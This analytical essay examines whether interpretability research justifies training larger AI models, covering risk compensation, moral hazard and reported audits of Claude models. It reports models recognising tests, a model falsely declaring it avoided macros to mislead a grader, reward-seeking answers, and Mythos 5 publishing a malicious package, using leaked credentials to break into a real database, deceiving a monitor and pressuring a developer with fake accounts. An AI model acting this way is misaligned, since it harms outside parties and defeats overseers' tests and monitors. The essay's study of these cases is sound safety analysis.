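### A correction to the research, but to the scaling too?

The two shifts look like healthy research decisions. Both teams explained themselves in public, and Google DeepMind's team described its own tactical errors in some detail. Hendrycks thanked Nanda for this, saying that most people pivot quietly, but added that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. Ngo, by contrast, worried that requiring every project to show a path to usefulness within ten years might cause the field to miss its most important discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world.

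The shifts weaken the most ambitious version of the case for building larger models. Someone who accepted larger models in 2023 because researchers would eventually understand them completely has lost much of that reason, since one of the leading teams now considers that goal far out of reach. Amodei's target for 2027 is less affected, because a collection of good detectors might find most problems without anyone understanding the whole model, and practical work is probably a faster way to build them.

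But the case for continuing depends on interpretability keeping up, and some of Lindsey's reasons suggest that it is falling behind. Anthropic trained a model that does more of its reasoning out of sight, and its researchers now have to find new ways to monitor that reasoning. That makes their work more valuable, but it also gives Anthropic less reason to train the next model soon. A company that really relied on interpretability progress to justify training larger models would slow its training schedule when interpretability had setbacks.

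### Whether companies would have built the models anyway

AI companies would probably have kept building larger models without progress in interpretability. Amodei thinks the economic value of AI makes a slowdown very unlikely. He wrote in 2025 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "some interpretability efforts" but should put more resources into them, and companies that invested less in the research also went on building larger models. The comparison is rough because these companies compete with one another, but it suggests that interpretability isn't what makes companies scale.

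Companies still want interpretability research. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This interest could have several motives, including safety, better products and a better reputation.

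A justification for scaling can matter even if it isn't the reason a company scales. It might persuade a worried researcher to join the company or a legislator to oppose a pause. Testing this would require evidence such as surveys of why safety researchers accept jobs or records of which arguments legislators relied on. Without such evidence, Segerie's claim about the story that interpretability supports is plausible but unproven.

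If companies would have built the models anyway, interpretability research deserves little blame for their existence. Even a modest interpretability tool would then help, because the dangerous models would exist with or without it. This is a reason to do the research on whatever models exist, but it doesn't show that a company has to build a larger one to do it.

### Evidence that interpretability made a difference

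The simplest test is to give some auditors interpretability tools, withhold them from others, and see who finds more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test with AI agents, which investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with natural language autoencoders did better than those with other methods, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. This is good evidence that the tool helps auditors, at least with planted faults.

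It is harder to show that interpretability makes a company's models safer overall. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests its case about misalignment in high-stakes settings on eight claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, based on its earlier models, on deliberately adversarial training processes, on how it trained the models in question, and on its alignment assessment. Interpretability findings would presumably be part of the assessment. A reviewer could remove them and see how much the estimated risk rises. If it hardly rises, the company isn't relying on interpretability, even if its publicity suggests that it is.

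An outside reviewer would need good access to Anthropic's evidence to do this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the case on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review but made no redactions. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

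Anthropic's argument also depends partly on limits to what its models can do. It first claims that they are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", and it acknowledges as a limitation of the argument that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. This complicates the case for building larger models. If limited capability helps keep the risk low, a more capable model weakens that protection, and interpretability or some other safeguard would have to make up the difference. A company could show that interpretability can do this by writing down, before it trains the next model, which findings would make it stop.

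## Whether a safety tool leads developers to take more risk

A company could write down which findings would make it stop, look for them with its interpretability tools and find none. It would then have some reason to think its model was safer than before. But it might then give the model more users, more freedom or less supervision, and so cancel out the gain in safety. Critics who expect this are relying on moral hazard (the company takes more risk because other people would bear much of the harm), risk compensation (it takes more risk because it feels safer) or both.

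### Who pays for an accident

Suppose that releasing a model would earn a company $100 million and carry a 1% chance of an accident costing $30 billion. The expected harm is $300 million. If the company would have to pay 40% of the damage, its expected loss is $120 million, so it holds the model back. Then it acquires a tool that cuts the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.8%. Its expected loss falls to $96 million, and it releases the model. Other people's expected loss rises from zero to $144 million.

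Nobody in this example believes anything false. The trouble comes from the 60% that the company doesn't pay. If it had to pay for everything, its expected loss would still be $240 million and it would keep waiting. (The release might be worthwhile anyway if customers gained enough from it.)

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes AI development as a classic case of moral hazard, because the harm falls on users and the public while competition discourages developers from taking precautions. Insurance covers part of the harm. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, but that expectation does not extend to catastrophic losses.

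*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this incentive with three competing labs. A catastrophe would destroy every lab's business, so none can ignore it, but each lab counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. In the main scenario, the labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A common rule on how much computing power they devote to research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. Gan takes the 75% from another group's scenario as an assumption, so the comparison matters more than the exact figures. Moral hazard is the smaller cause of the gap in risk, as the contest for commercial leadership accounts for 65% of it by Gan's averaged estimate.

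### The arithmetic of feeling safer

Risk compensation can happen even to someone who would bear all the harm. Let r be the share by which a tool cuts the chance of serious harm each time someone uses a model, and let g be the share by which the trust it creates raises risky use. Expected harm then changes by the factor

(1 − r)(1 + g)

If r is 20% and g is 50%, the factor is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so a tool that works has raised expected harm by 20%. Harm stays the same when the factor is 1, which gives a break-even point of

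g = r ÷ (1 − r)

or 25% in this example.

| Cut in harm per use (r) | Break-even rise in risky use | Change in harm if risky use rises by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | +43% |
| 20% | 25% | +20% |
| 50% | 100% | −25% |
| 90% | 900% | −85% |

A small increase in use can therefore cancel the benefit of a weak tool, but almost no plausible increase would cancel the benefit of a very good one. The formula treats all use as equally dangerous, so if a developer responds by trusting the model with more dangerous tasks, the result is worse than the table shows.

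People respond to the protection they believe they have, which may be larger than r. Call the believed cut b. If they raise their use until the harm they expect is back where it started, use rises to 1 ÷ (1 − b) times its old level, and actual harm changes by the factor

(1 − r) ÷ (1 − b)

Suppose developers respond to a safety tool by increasing their use until they believe total harm is back to its original level. If they are right about how well the tool works, total harm doesn't change. If the tool cuts the harm per use by 20% but they believe it cuts it by 50%, they double their use and total harm rises by 60%. If they are more cautious and raise their use by only half, they will think total harm has fallen by 25% when it has risen by 20%.

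The earlier example of a search through 30% of a model shows how wide this gap could become. If a developer rejects every model in which the search finds a dangerous mechanism, the chance that a model that passes contains one falls from 10% to 7.8%, a cut of about 22%. Someone who assumes that the search covered everything will think the cut is about 78%. In the extreme case, that person would increase use until the harm they expected was back at its old level. Use would then rise to 4.6 times its old level, and actual harm to about 3.6 times.

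### How large the offset could get

False beliefs aren't necessary for a complete offset. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a lab that knows the danger exactly and chooses how capable a system to deploy. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), where C is capability and S is the amount of safety work that other people have done. If all goes well, the outcome is worth C + k to the lab, where k is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The lab does best by choosing

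C = S − k

or by deploying nothing if S is smaller than k.

If k is 0, doubling the safety work makes the lab double its capability, and the chance of survival stays at 37%. If k is 1, more safety work lowers the chance of survival. With S at 1, the lab deploys nothing and survival is certain. With S at 2, the chance of survival falls to 61%, and with S at 4, to 47%, because the lab finds it worthwhile to deploy systems that it would not have deployed otherwise.

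These results assume that capability can grow without limit. If the lab can't go beyond a capability of 3, raising S from 4 to 8 lifts the chance of survival from 47% to 69%. The essay compares this with flying. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, so there would be fewer crashes. Once people were flying, further safety work made each flight much safer, since airlines had little to gain by flying recklessly.

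Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model in which competition among several companies can completely erode the benefit of a safety breakthrough. The group considers it highly unlikely in practice that extra risk-taking would more than offset the benefit, whereas *Notes on risk compensation* treats this as a serious possibility. Both say there is little or no offset when developers are already building the most capable systems they can.

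### Fifty years of argument about cars

The empirical dispute goes back to Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*. In the 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other protections. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, Peltzman found that these rules had not reduced deaths. He concluded that drivers had taken more risks, and that additional deaths among people outside the cars had offset the lives saved inside them. If he was right, this was moral hazard as well as risk compensation, because drivers got the benefit while pedestrians bore the added harm.

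Other researchers soon challenged Peltzman's conclusion, beginning with Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used detailed data on 236,000 vehicles and linked the rules to far fewer occupant deaths. It also found somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the safety gains from engineering appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset.

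The idea survived partly because the data are rarely good enough to confirm or reject it. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State, many of whom had switched to cars with airbags or antilock brakes. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and the researchers inferred that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips. But their best estimate was that airbags cut the chance of an evident injury by about 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points, and their sample contained only 16 accidents that serious. That estimate is compatible with drivers offsetting all of the safety benefit or none of it.

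Some of the disagreement is over what "risk compensation" means. *Questioning risk compensation*, a Danish study of HIV prevention, uses the term only when riskier behavior completely offsets the benefit of a safety measure, so evidence against risk compensation in that sense doesn't rule out a partial offset. Masliah (2018), in *Risk Compensation*, concludes that adaptation usually shrinks the benefit without eliminating it, which seems the most reasonable reading of the road evidence.

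Research on face masks during the pandemic was equally mixed. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against risk compensation. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone in a mask, but in five of six field experiments, they kept the same distance or more when masks were involved. This difference is a reason to be cautious about predicting developers' behaviour from laboratory experiments with volunteers.

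### Which conditions hold for AI developers

Masliah lists four conditions that the injury researcher Hedlund proposed to help predict an offset. People are unlikely to change their behaviour if they don't notice the safety measure, if it doesn't affect them physically or mentally, if they have no motive to change, or if somebody tightly controls what they do.

AI developers notice interpretability tools because their own staff run them, and a reassuring result could make them think they face less danger. They also have a strong motive to trade any added safety for capability, because a more capable model may win customers from a rival. Racing drivers have a similar motive, since driving slightly faster can decide a race. *Notes on risk compensation* reports that the evidence that riskier driving offsets much of the gain from safety measures is especially strong in NASCAR.

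Outside control of AI developers is weak. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan points out, it commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

Feedback also affects how much risk people take. *A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking*, which examines pilots, notes that accidents are rare, so people who take risks may see nothing wrong with doing so. AI developers get some warnings, such as the incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. But a fault that their tools have missed may give no warning, and each month without an incident will seem to confirm that the tools work.

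It is much less clear that developers are holding anything back. If they aren't, a safety tool can't lead them to speed up, just as an airbag can't lead a driver to go faster if the accelerator is already on the floor. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* made this objection about AI, and the essay's author guessed that developers had shown little restraint so far, but that this could well change as the potential benefits and dangers of AI systems grew. It may be changing now. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in September Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. If companies do slow down, a reassuring interpretability result will be more likely to make them speed up again.

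### Would this condemn every safety measure?

Ngo's complaint about seat belts also applies here, since an argument that counts against all safety work probably contains a mistake. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, try to identify when such an argument applies. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk, which will only help her climb higher and fall further. Similarly, if AI is certain to fail badly at some point, and a more powerful system would do more damage, a measure that postpones the first failure makes it worse. They say the argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

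The argument's weak point is its assumption that the fall is certain. An interpretability tool that finds a fault in time for developers to remove it may prevent a failure. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety would have to become almost perfect as AI grew more powerful, but that is a reason to worry about AI in general more than about any one tool. The formula also counts against fewer measures than their argument does, because it counts against a measure only when g exceeds r ÷ (1 − r). Most of the later evidence suggests that g does not exceed that threshold for the car safety rules.

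### When competition decides the speed

If rivalry makes companies release their models whatever their tools show, g is close to zero.

An experiment with 338 people gives some reason to doubt that a safety tool would lead developers to take more risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants raced by choosing safe or unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development was faster and paid more, but raised a player's own chance of a setback. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose unsafe development. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to when they were falling behind, although the researchers hadn't planned those analyses in advance. If people respond little to such a large change in risk, they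 may also respond little to an interpretability report. However, participants risked only their own winnings, and AI companies have more time to study the odds.

Fudenberg and Koh show that better safety could slow a race. In their model, two companies can advance without danger as long as they stay behind a safety threshold, which moves forward at a fixed speed. If that speed is higher, companies can grow faster while staying behind the threshold, so they give up less profit by holding back. Suppose that future profits lose 10% of their value a year, that profits grow by 5% a year at full speed, and that racing ahead of the threshold adds a 3% yearly risk of ruin. Racing together is worth 12.5 years of today's profits to each company. Keeping pace with the threshold is worth less, 11.1 years, if the threshold moves at a fifth of full speed, but more, 16.7 years, if it moves at four-fifths.

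Even with safety progress, each company in this model may still race because it expects the other to. The model also assumes that the companies know exactly where the threshold is. If they mistook a partial result for a complete one, their estimate of the threshold would change but the threshold itself would not, so they could be racing while believing they were keeping pace.

### What would count as evidence

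The case that safety tools lead AI developers to take more risk so far rests largely on theory and on what people in the field say. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and steering a model's internal activity, warns in an appendix that its own work may make people worry less about deceptive models, which may encourage developers or countries to race harder. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote that there is solid evidence that "we can manage these misalignments while scaling up", according to AEI's *AI Has Been a Race to the Bottom Towards Alignment*. The remark connects reassurance with scaling, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would have scaled more slowly without the evidence.

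Measuring g would give better evidence. A developer could give a new interpretability tool to some randomly chosen product teams a few months before the others, and record how many people may use each team's model, which systems it can reach, how often a person must approve its actions, and how much other testing the team drops. If the teams with the tool loosened these limits sooner after a clean result, that would be risk compensation. Risk compensation would do net harm only if the extra exposure exceeded the break-even point, so the developer would also need to estimate r, perhaps using models with planted faults.

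Comparing use before and after a developer adopts a tool would overstate the tool's effect on use, because the use of AI is growing anyway. Suppose risky use rises by 50% after a developer adopts a tool with an r of 20%, and by 40% at similar companies without one. The tool then accounts for a rise of about 7% (1.5 ÷ 1.4), and expected harm is about 14% lower than it would have been without the tool. If use at the other companies had risen by only 10%, the tool would account for a rise of about 36%, and expected harm would be about 9% higher.

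How teams respond to bad results is also evidence. The tool is reducing exposure if teams delay a release when it finds a fault and change nothing when it finds none. If they expand the release after clean results and explain away bad ones, the critics are right that the tool leads them to take more risk.

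## Whether findings have raised or lowered concern about released models

Nobody has run that experiment on product teams, but there is a record of what interpretability researchers have found in released models and what the developer did next. Most of it concerns Anthropic's Claude models. A finding can change people's concern about a model, their trust in a test of it, or their trust in the developer, and it can raise one of these while lowering another.

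### Tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to do things like delete evidence, but more than 80% of the time it remarked on being tested. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, researchers ran a series of experiments in which they suppressed 14 internal patterns, or features, that they suspected of supporting evaluation awareness, such as one labelled "fake or suspicious content". Suppressing each one made the model mention tests less often. In some cases it also led the model to misbehave, usually in 1–5% of scenarios and at most in 8–9%. Suppressing ten random features just as strongly led to no misconduct, so the effect wasn't simply a result of disturbing the model.

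Part of the perfect score came from the model recognising the scenarios, so the test was less reliable than it had seemed. Anthropic still found the results somewhat reassuring, because the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than that even when it was less suspicious that it was being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* likewise concluded that the results don't suggest a secretly misaligned model.

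With only 100 scenarios, a gap between 8 or 9 cases and 11 could easily be chance. The comparison is more convincing on a test of research sabotage, where suppression produced misconduct in one or a few of 50 trials, against a rate of over 40% for Sonnet 4. On a test about financial crimes, misconduct stayed at zero whatever the researchers suppressed. But an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to suppression, in some cases misbehaving more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour came partly from evaluation awareness and partly from real improvement during training. That seems right, though suppressing one pattern may leave others in place, so nobody knows what the model would do if it were sure it wasn't being tested.

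The J-space experiment on blackmail used a different tool and gave a similar result for Sonnet 4.5. This agreement makes the finding fairly solid, although the same company ran both experiments.

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 despite the finding, which it published in the model's system card. Futurism's *Out of Alignment* reports that Anthropic called it its "most aligned model yet". Fortune (2025) reported that the model often understood when it was being tested, so the public heard about this problem as well as Anthropic's claim.

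The clearest change came in the next system card, for Claude Haiku 4.5, when Anthropic declined to publish full results from scenarios about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. In the passage that Willison quotes, the company explains that the model often said it was being tested and probably suspected it at other times too, so it didn't trust the results to show how the model would behave in real situations. Anthropic still released Haiku 4.5, with one fewer test as evidence of its safety.

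### What Claude Opus 4.6 left unsaid

A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 through the blackmail scenario before release, the model refused to blackmail anyone and did not mention a test in its reasoning. But a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into English, described the model as thinking that "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

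Nobody can verify such a description directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether it changed when it should. They compared test transcripts with real use, rewrote scenarios to make them more realistic, and steered the model's evaluation awareness up or down. Each time, the tool's measure of suspicion changed as they had predicted, even in transcripts where the model hardly ever mentioned tests.

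False alarms don't seem to explain the result, at least for coding work. A transcript counted as suspicious if the tool's description of any one of 50 randomly chosen tokens mentioned a test. With a false alarm on only 1% of tokens, the tool would flag about 40% of transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰, if the errors were independent). But it flagged only two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own everyday coding, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

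This finding should lower confidence in the blackmail test more than it raises concern about Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released. A model that refuses when it suspects a trick might also refuse if it suspected nothing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the tool on a case of apparent dishonesty, and the results made the model look better. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. The autoencoder's output suggested that the model had worked out the sum in advance and returned to its own answer. References to deception appeared only when the model answered, so the researchers took them as a sign that it had noticed the mismatch, not that it was planning to deceive.

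An attribution graph confirmed that the model had calculated 491 beforehand and relied on that answer more than on the calculator. The model plausibly had no plan to deceive, but the graph didn't confirm this. The evidence for it is weaker because it depends on the tool finding no sign of deception at earlier tokens, and the tool reads one layer and sometimes invents details.

The most useful result for Anthropic was probably the one about foreign languages. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The autoencoder suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user wasn't a native English speaker. In one case it still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the question. They guessed that somebody had translated training prompts into English and left the replies in the original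 language, and then found training data like that. Anyone at the company could check that data, which makes it much better confirmation than a second reading of the activations.

### Emotions, manipulation and a hidden grader

In April 2026 Anthropic's researchers reported that Claude has internal representations of emotions that influence its outputs, though the finding doesn't show whether Claude feels anything. It is unclear whether this should raise or lower concern. An internal state that pushes a model towards misconduct is dangerous, but a developer that can measure the state may be able to catch the misconduct early.

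Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models, also found features with emotional labels. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the methods, lists "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" alongside "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "rootkit/backdoor". The researchers used gradients, which estimate how much a small change in a feature would alter the output, to pick out the features that mattered. The list alone is weak evidence of bad intent, however alarming the labels sound, because a model that helps people defend computers would need some of these concepts.

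In a more troubling case from the audit of Mythos Preview, the model had to complete a programming task without using macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a line to the program declaring that it hadn't. Its written reasoning never mentioned a grader, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the autoencoder described the model as thinking about one and treating the false declaration as a way to mislead the grader.

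A careful reader could have caught the cheating without the tool, because the false line of code is visible. The autoencoder's description also included a motive, which nobody can check directly. The researchers tested a similar motive in Opus 4.6, using a toy exercise where the user asked for an odd number but the instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the tool's description, turned the edited description back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers much more often. This makes it more believable that the tool can read such motives, but the evidence is from a different model.

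Anthropic has restricted the later Claude Mythos 5 to partners and offers the public Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards against hacking. The restriction seems to follow from the Mythos models' ability to hack other people's computers, and nothing suggests that the internal findings caused it.

### Whether Mythos 5 believed its own excuse

The hardest test for interpretability so far came from the incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. Anthropic began looking for them only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a sealed test environment. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents. A fourth was in transcripts that this search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious.

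In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Mythos 5 had to find a hidden piece of data in a hacking exercise. Its instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into a security company's live database. While doing this, it kept writing that the internet around it was a simulation.

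In July Anthropic largely accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It took that back in a longer assessment in September, writing that it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". So the false reassurance in this case came from the model's written reasoning, and interpretability was one of the methods Anthropic used to question it.

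Most of the evidence against the model's explanation came from experiments on its behaviour:

- Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for only about 1% of its actions.
- When researchers paused the transcript and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, it admitted this up to 88% of the time soon after it chose its plan, but almost never by the time it published the package.
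- It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told that the operators wouldn't read them, and in 13% otherwise.
- Strong hints that the target was real made it say so far more often at the point where it was settling on its plan (88%, up from about 11%), but it went ahead just as often.

The model abandoned its original route when researchers added an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet, but in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

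The internal evidence was weaker. One tool compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word. This tool found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences. The autoencoder described the environment as real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model called it simulated. It also found signs of rationalisation in 4% of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless. Anthropic points out that the phrase "building a justification for continuing" might just describe what the text was doing.

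Anthropic says these internal results are inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggest that the model doubted what it wrote. It trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more, because researchers have more experience with them. That ranking is slightly odd after an incident in which the written reasoning was misleading, but the caution about the internal tools looks justified. The 44 flagged actions would be more informative if compared with the number the tool flags when an environment really is simulated.

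The assessment's main conclusion is that Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. The behavioural experiments show both, so the conclusion would hardly change without the interpretability results. Those results gave Anthropic a little more reason to suspect that the model partly knew better.

Results from the same internal tools were slightly favourable to the unreleased research model that caused another of the incidents. They showed no sign that its reasoning hid doubts about whether its surroundings were real, apart from one point where it seemed to rationalise carrying on. The model also stopped unprompted when it recognised a real company's name. In July Anthropic had singled out stopping unprompted as the behaviour it most wanted to see. But when researchers replayed the moment in September, the model backed off in only 5.5% of attempts. It took these replays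 to show that the good outcome may have been luck.

Mythos 5's plausible excuse also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, another Claude model that reads transcripts for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the written reasoning, but about half when researchers hid that reasoning. A plausible explanation can make human reviewers overconfident in the same way.

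### Better models or more suspicious ones

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise and ran newer models through it. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In another set of tasks, which a model could finish only by probing the boundary of its test environment, Mythos 5 tried to cross that boundary in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

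These numbers are good news only if they predict what the models do in the real world. But in the hacking exercise, the newer models did harm only after writing that everything was simulated, which was true. Anthropic therefore can't tell how much of the remaining misconduct comes from correctly guessing that a setting is simulated and how much from the old habit of explaining evidence away.

Evaluation awareness seems to have distorted the tests in opposite directions. Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it suspected someone was testing its morals. In the hacking exercises, models that decided the targets were fake seem to have been more likely to attack them. A developer who knows only that a model recognises tests can't tell whether the results look too good or too bad.

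The UK AI Security Institute has disagreed with Anthropic about a similar case. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model exceeded the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

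Interpretability could help answer this question. Researchers could suppress the newer models' suspicion of being tested, as they did with Sonnet 4.5, and see whether the improvement remains. If it did, that internal finding would be both reassuring and informative, because the experiment could have come out the other way.

### What made Anthropic stop or slow down

Anthropic did interrupt its work several times in 2026. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes what prompted it each time.

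| When | What Anthropic noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| February | Mythos Preview wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one | Undid three days of training and changed the training tasks |
| April | New training tasks were arriving faster than staff could vet them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning | Froze changes to the tasks for about a month and overhauled the system |
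| July and August | Claude models had entered real computer systems | Paused cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and higher-risk training for several weeks, while it added live monitors |

None of these decisions required looking at activations, because the signs were in the model's text, records of its actions or the training system. The decisions affected training and testing rather than a model already on sale, although undoing three days of training presumably delayed Mythos Preview slightly.

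After the incidents, Anthropic resumed most of the paused work, added a misconfigured hacking exercise to its pre-release tests, and set stricter rules for outside testers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the incidents also led Anthropic to raise one of the risk ratings in its August risk report from "very low" to "low". That rating covers models that tamper with the systems or decisions of organisations using them. The same report revealed that Anthropic's staff were already making heavy use of a more capable model than Mythos 5.

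Interpretability may have made release easier in one case. Anthropic's public models come with classifiers that block hacking, and Anthropic tested these on the incident transcripts using scores from probes. When the probes scored only the models' actions, they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three main incidents, and a single flag is enough to end a session. If these probes read activations, as probes usually do, a simple form of interpretability helps Anthropic release models that it would otherwise have to hold back. The probes have a narrow, measurable job and did it well on these transcripts, though critics could still call this an example of a safety tool leading to more exposure.

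### METR's two reviews

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is the most direct outside judgment on whether such evidence is good enough. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

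Limited capability is a reason that doesn't depend on anything researchers saw inside the models, so a reader could accept METR's conclusion and still give the interpretability findings almost no credit for it. Anthropic gives a similar warning on its contents page, where it lists as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. If so, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence, and the argument would have to rely more on interpretability than it has so far.

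The protection from limited capability may not last. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) examined the danger that AI speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR was better able to judge than in October because it used a private version of the risk report and a lot of other unpublished data.

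Some people don't think METR's agreement should reassure anyone. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. This is a good reason to discount METR when it agrees with Anthropic, but a weaker reason to discount what it said about the report's inadequacy, because friendship would tend to make METR more lenient.

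### Worrying about the model and trusting the company

When Anthropic reports that its model tried to mislead a grader, a reader may worry more about the model but also trust the company more, and the added trust can easily cancel the worry. After the break-ins, some observers suspected a sales pitch. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks in its title whether the disclosure was a real worry or marketing. Constellation analyst Chirag Mehta jokingly paraphrased the company's message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." An account of a model breaking into real companies does also advertise the model's capability.

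The September assessment is hard to reconcile with the theory that Anthropic's disclosures are marketing. In it, Anthropic admitted that its July account was wrong, that its first search had missed an incident, and that its tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It also published the full Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an investigation by METR with wide access to transcripts and staff. A company that wanted only to look powerful could have stopped after the July account. The correction is a reason to trust Anthropic's revised accounts and to be more careful with its initial ones, which newspapers usually report.

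### What the record leaves out

Developers decide which findings to publish, and this can greatly affect how reassuring the evidence looks, even if every published finding is true. Suppose a company makes ten reassuring findings and ten alarming ones, and publishes nine of the reassuring ones and five of the alarming ones. Then 64% of its published findings would be reassuring, compared with half of all its findings. Developers could also favor alarming findings, because a model that secretly schemes makes a more interesting paper than one that doesn't. Without a list of the tests a company ran, outsiders can't tell which bias is stronger.

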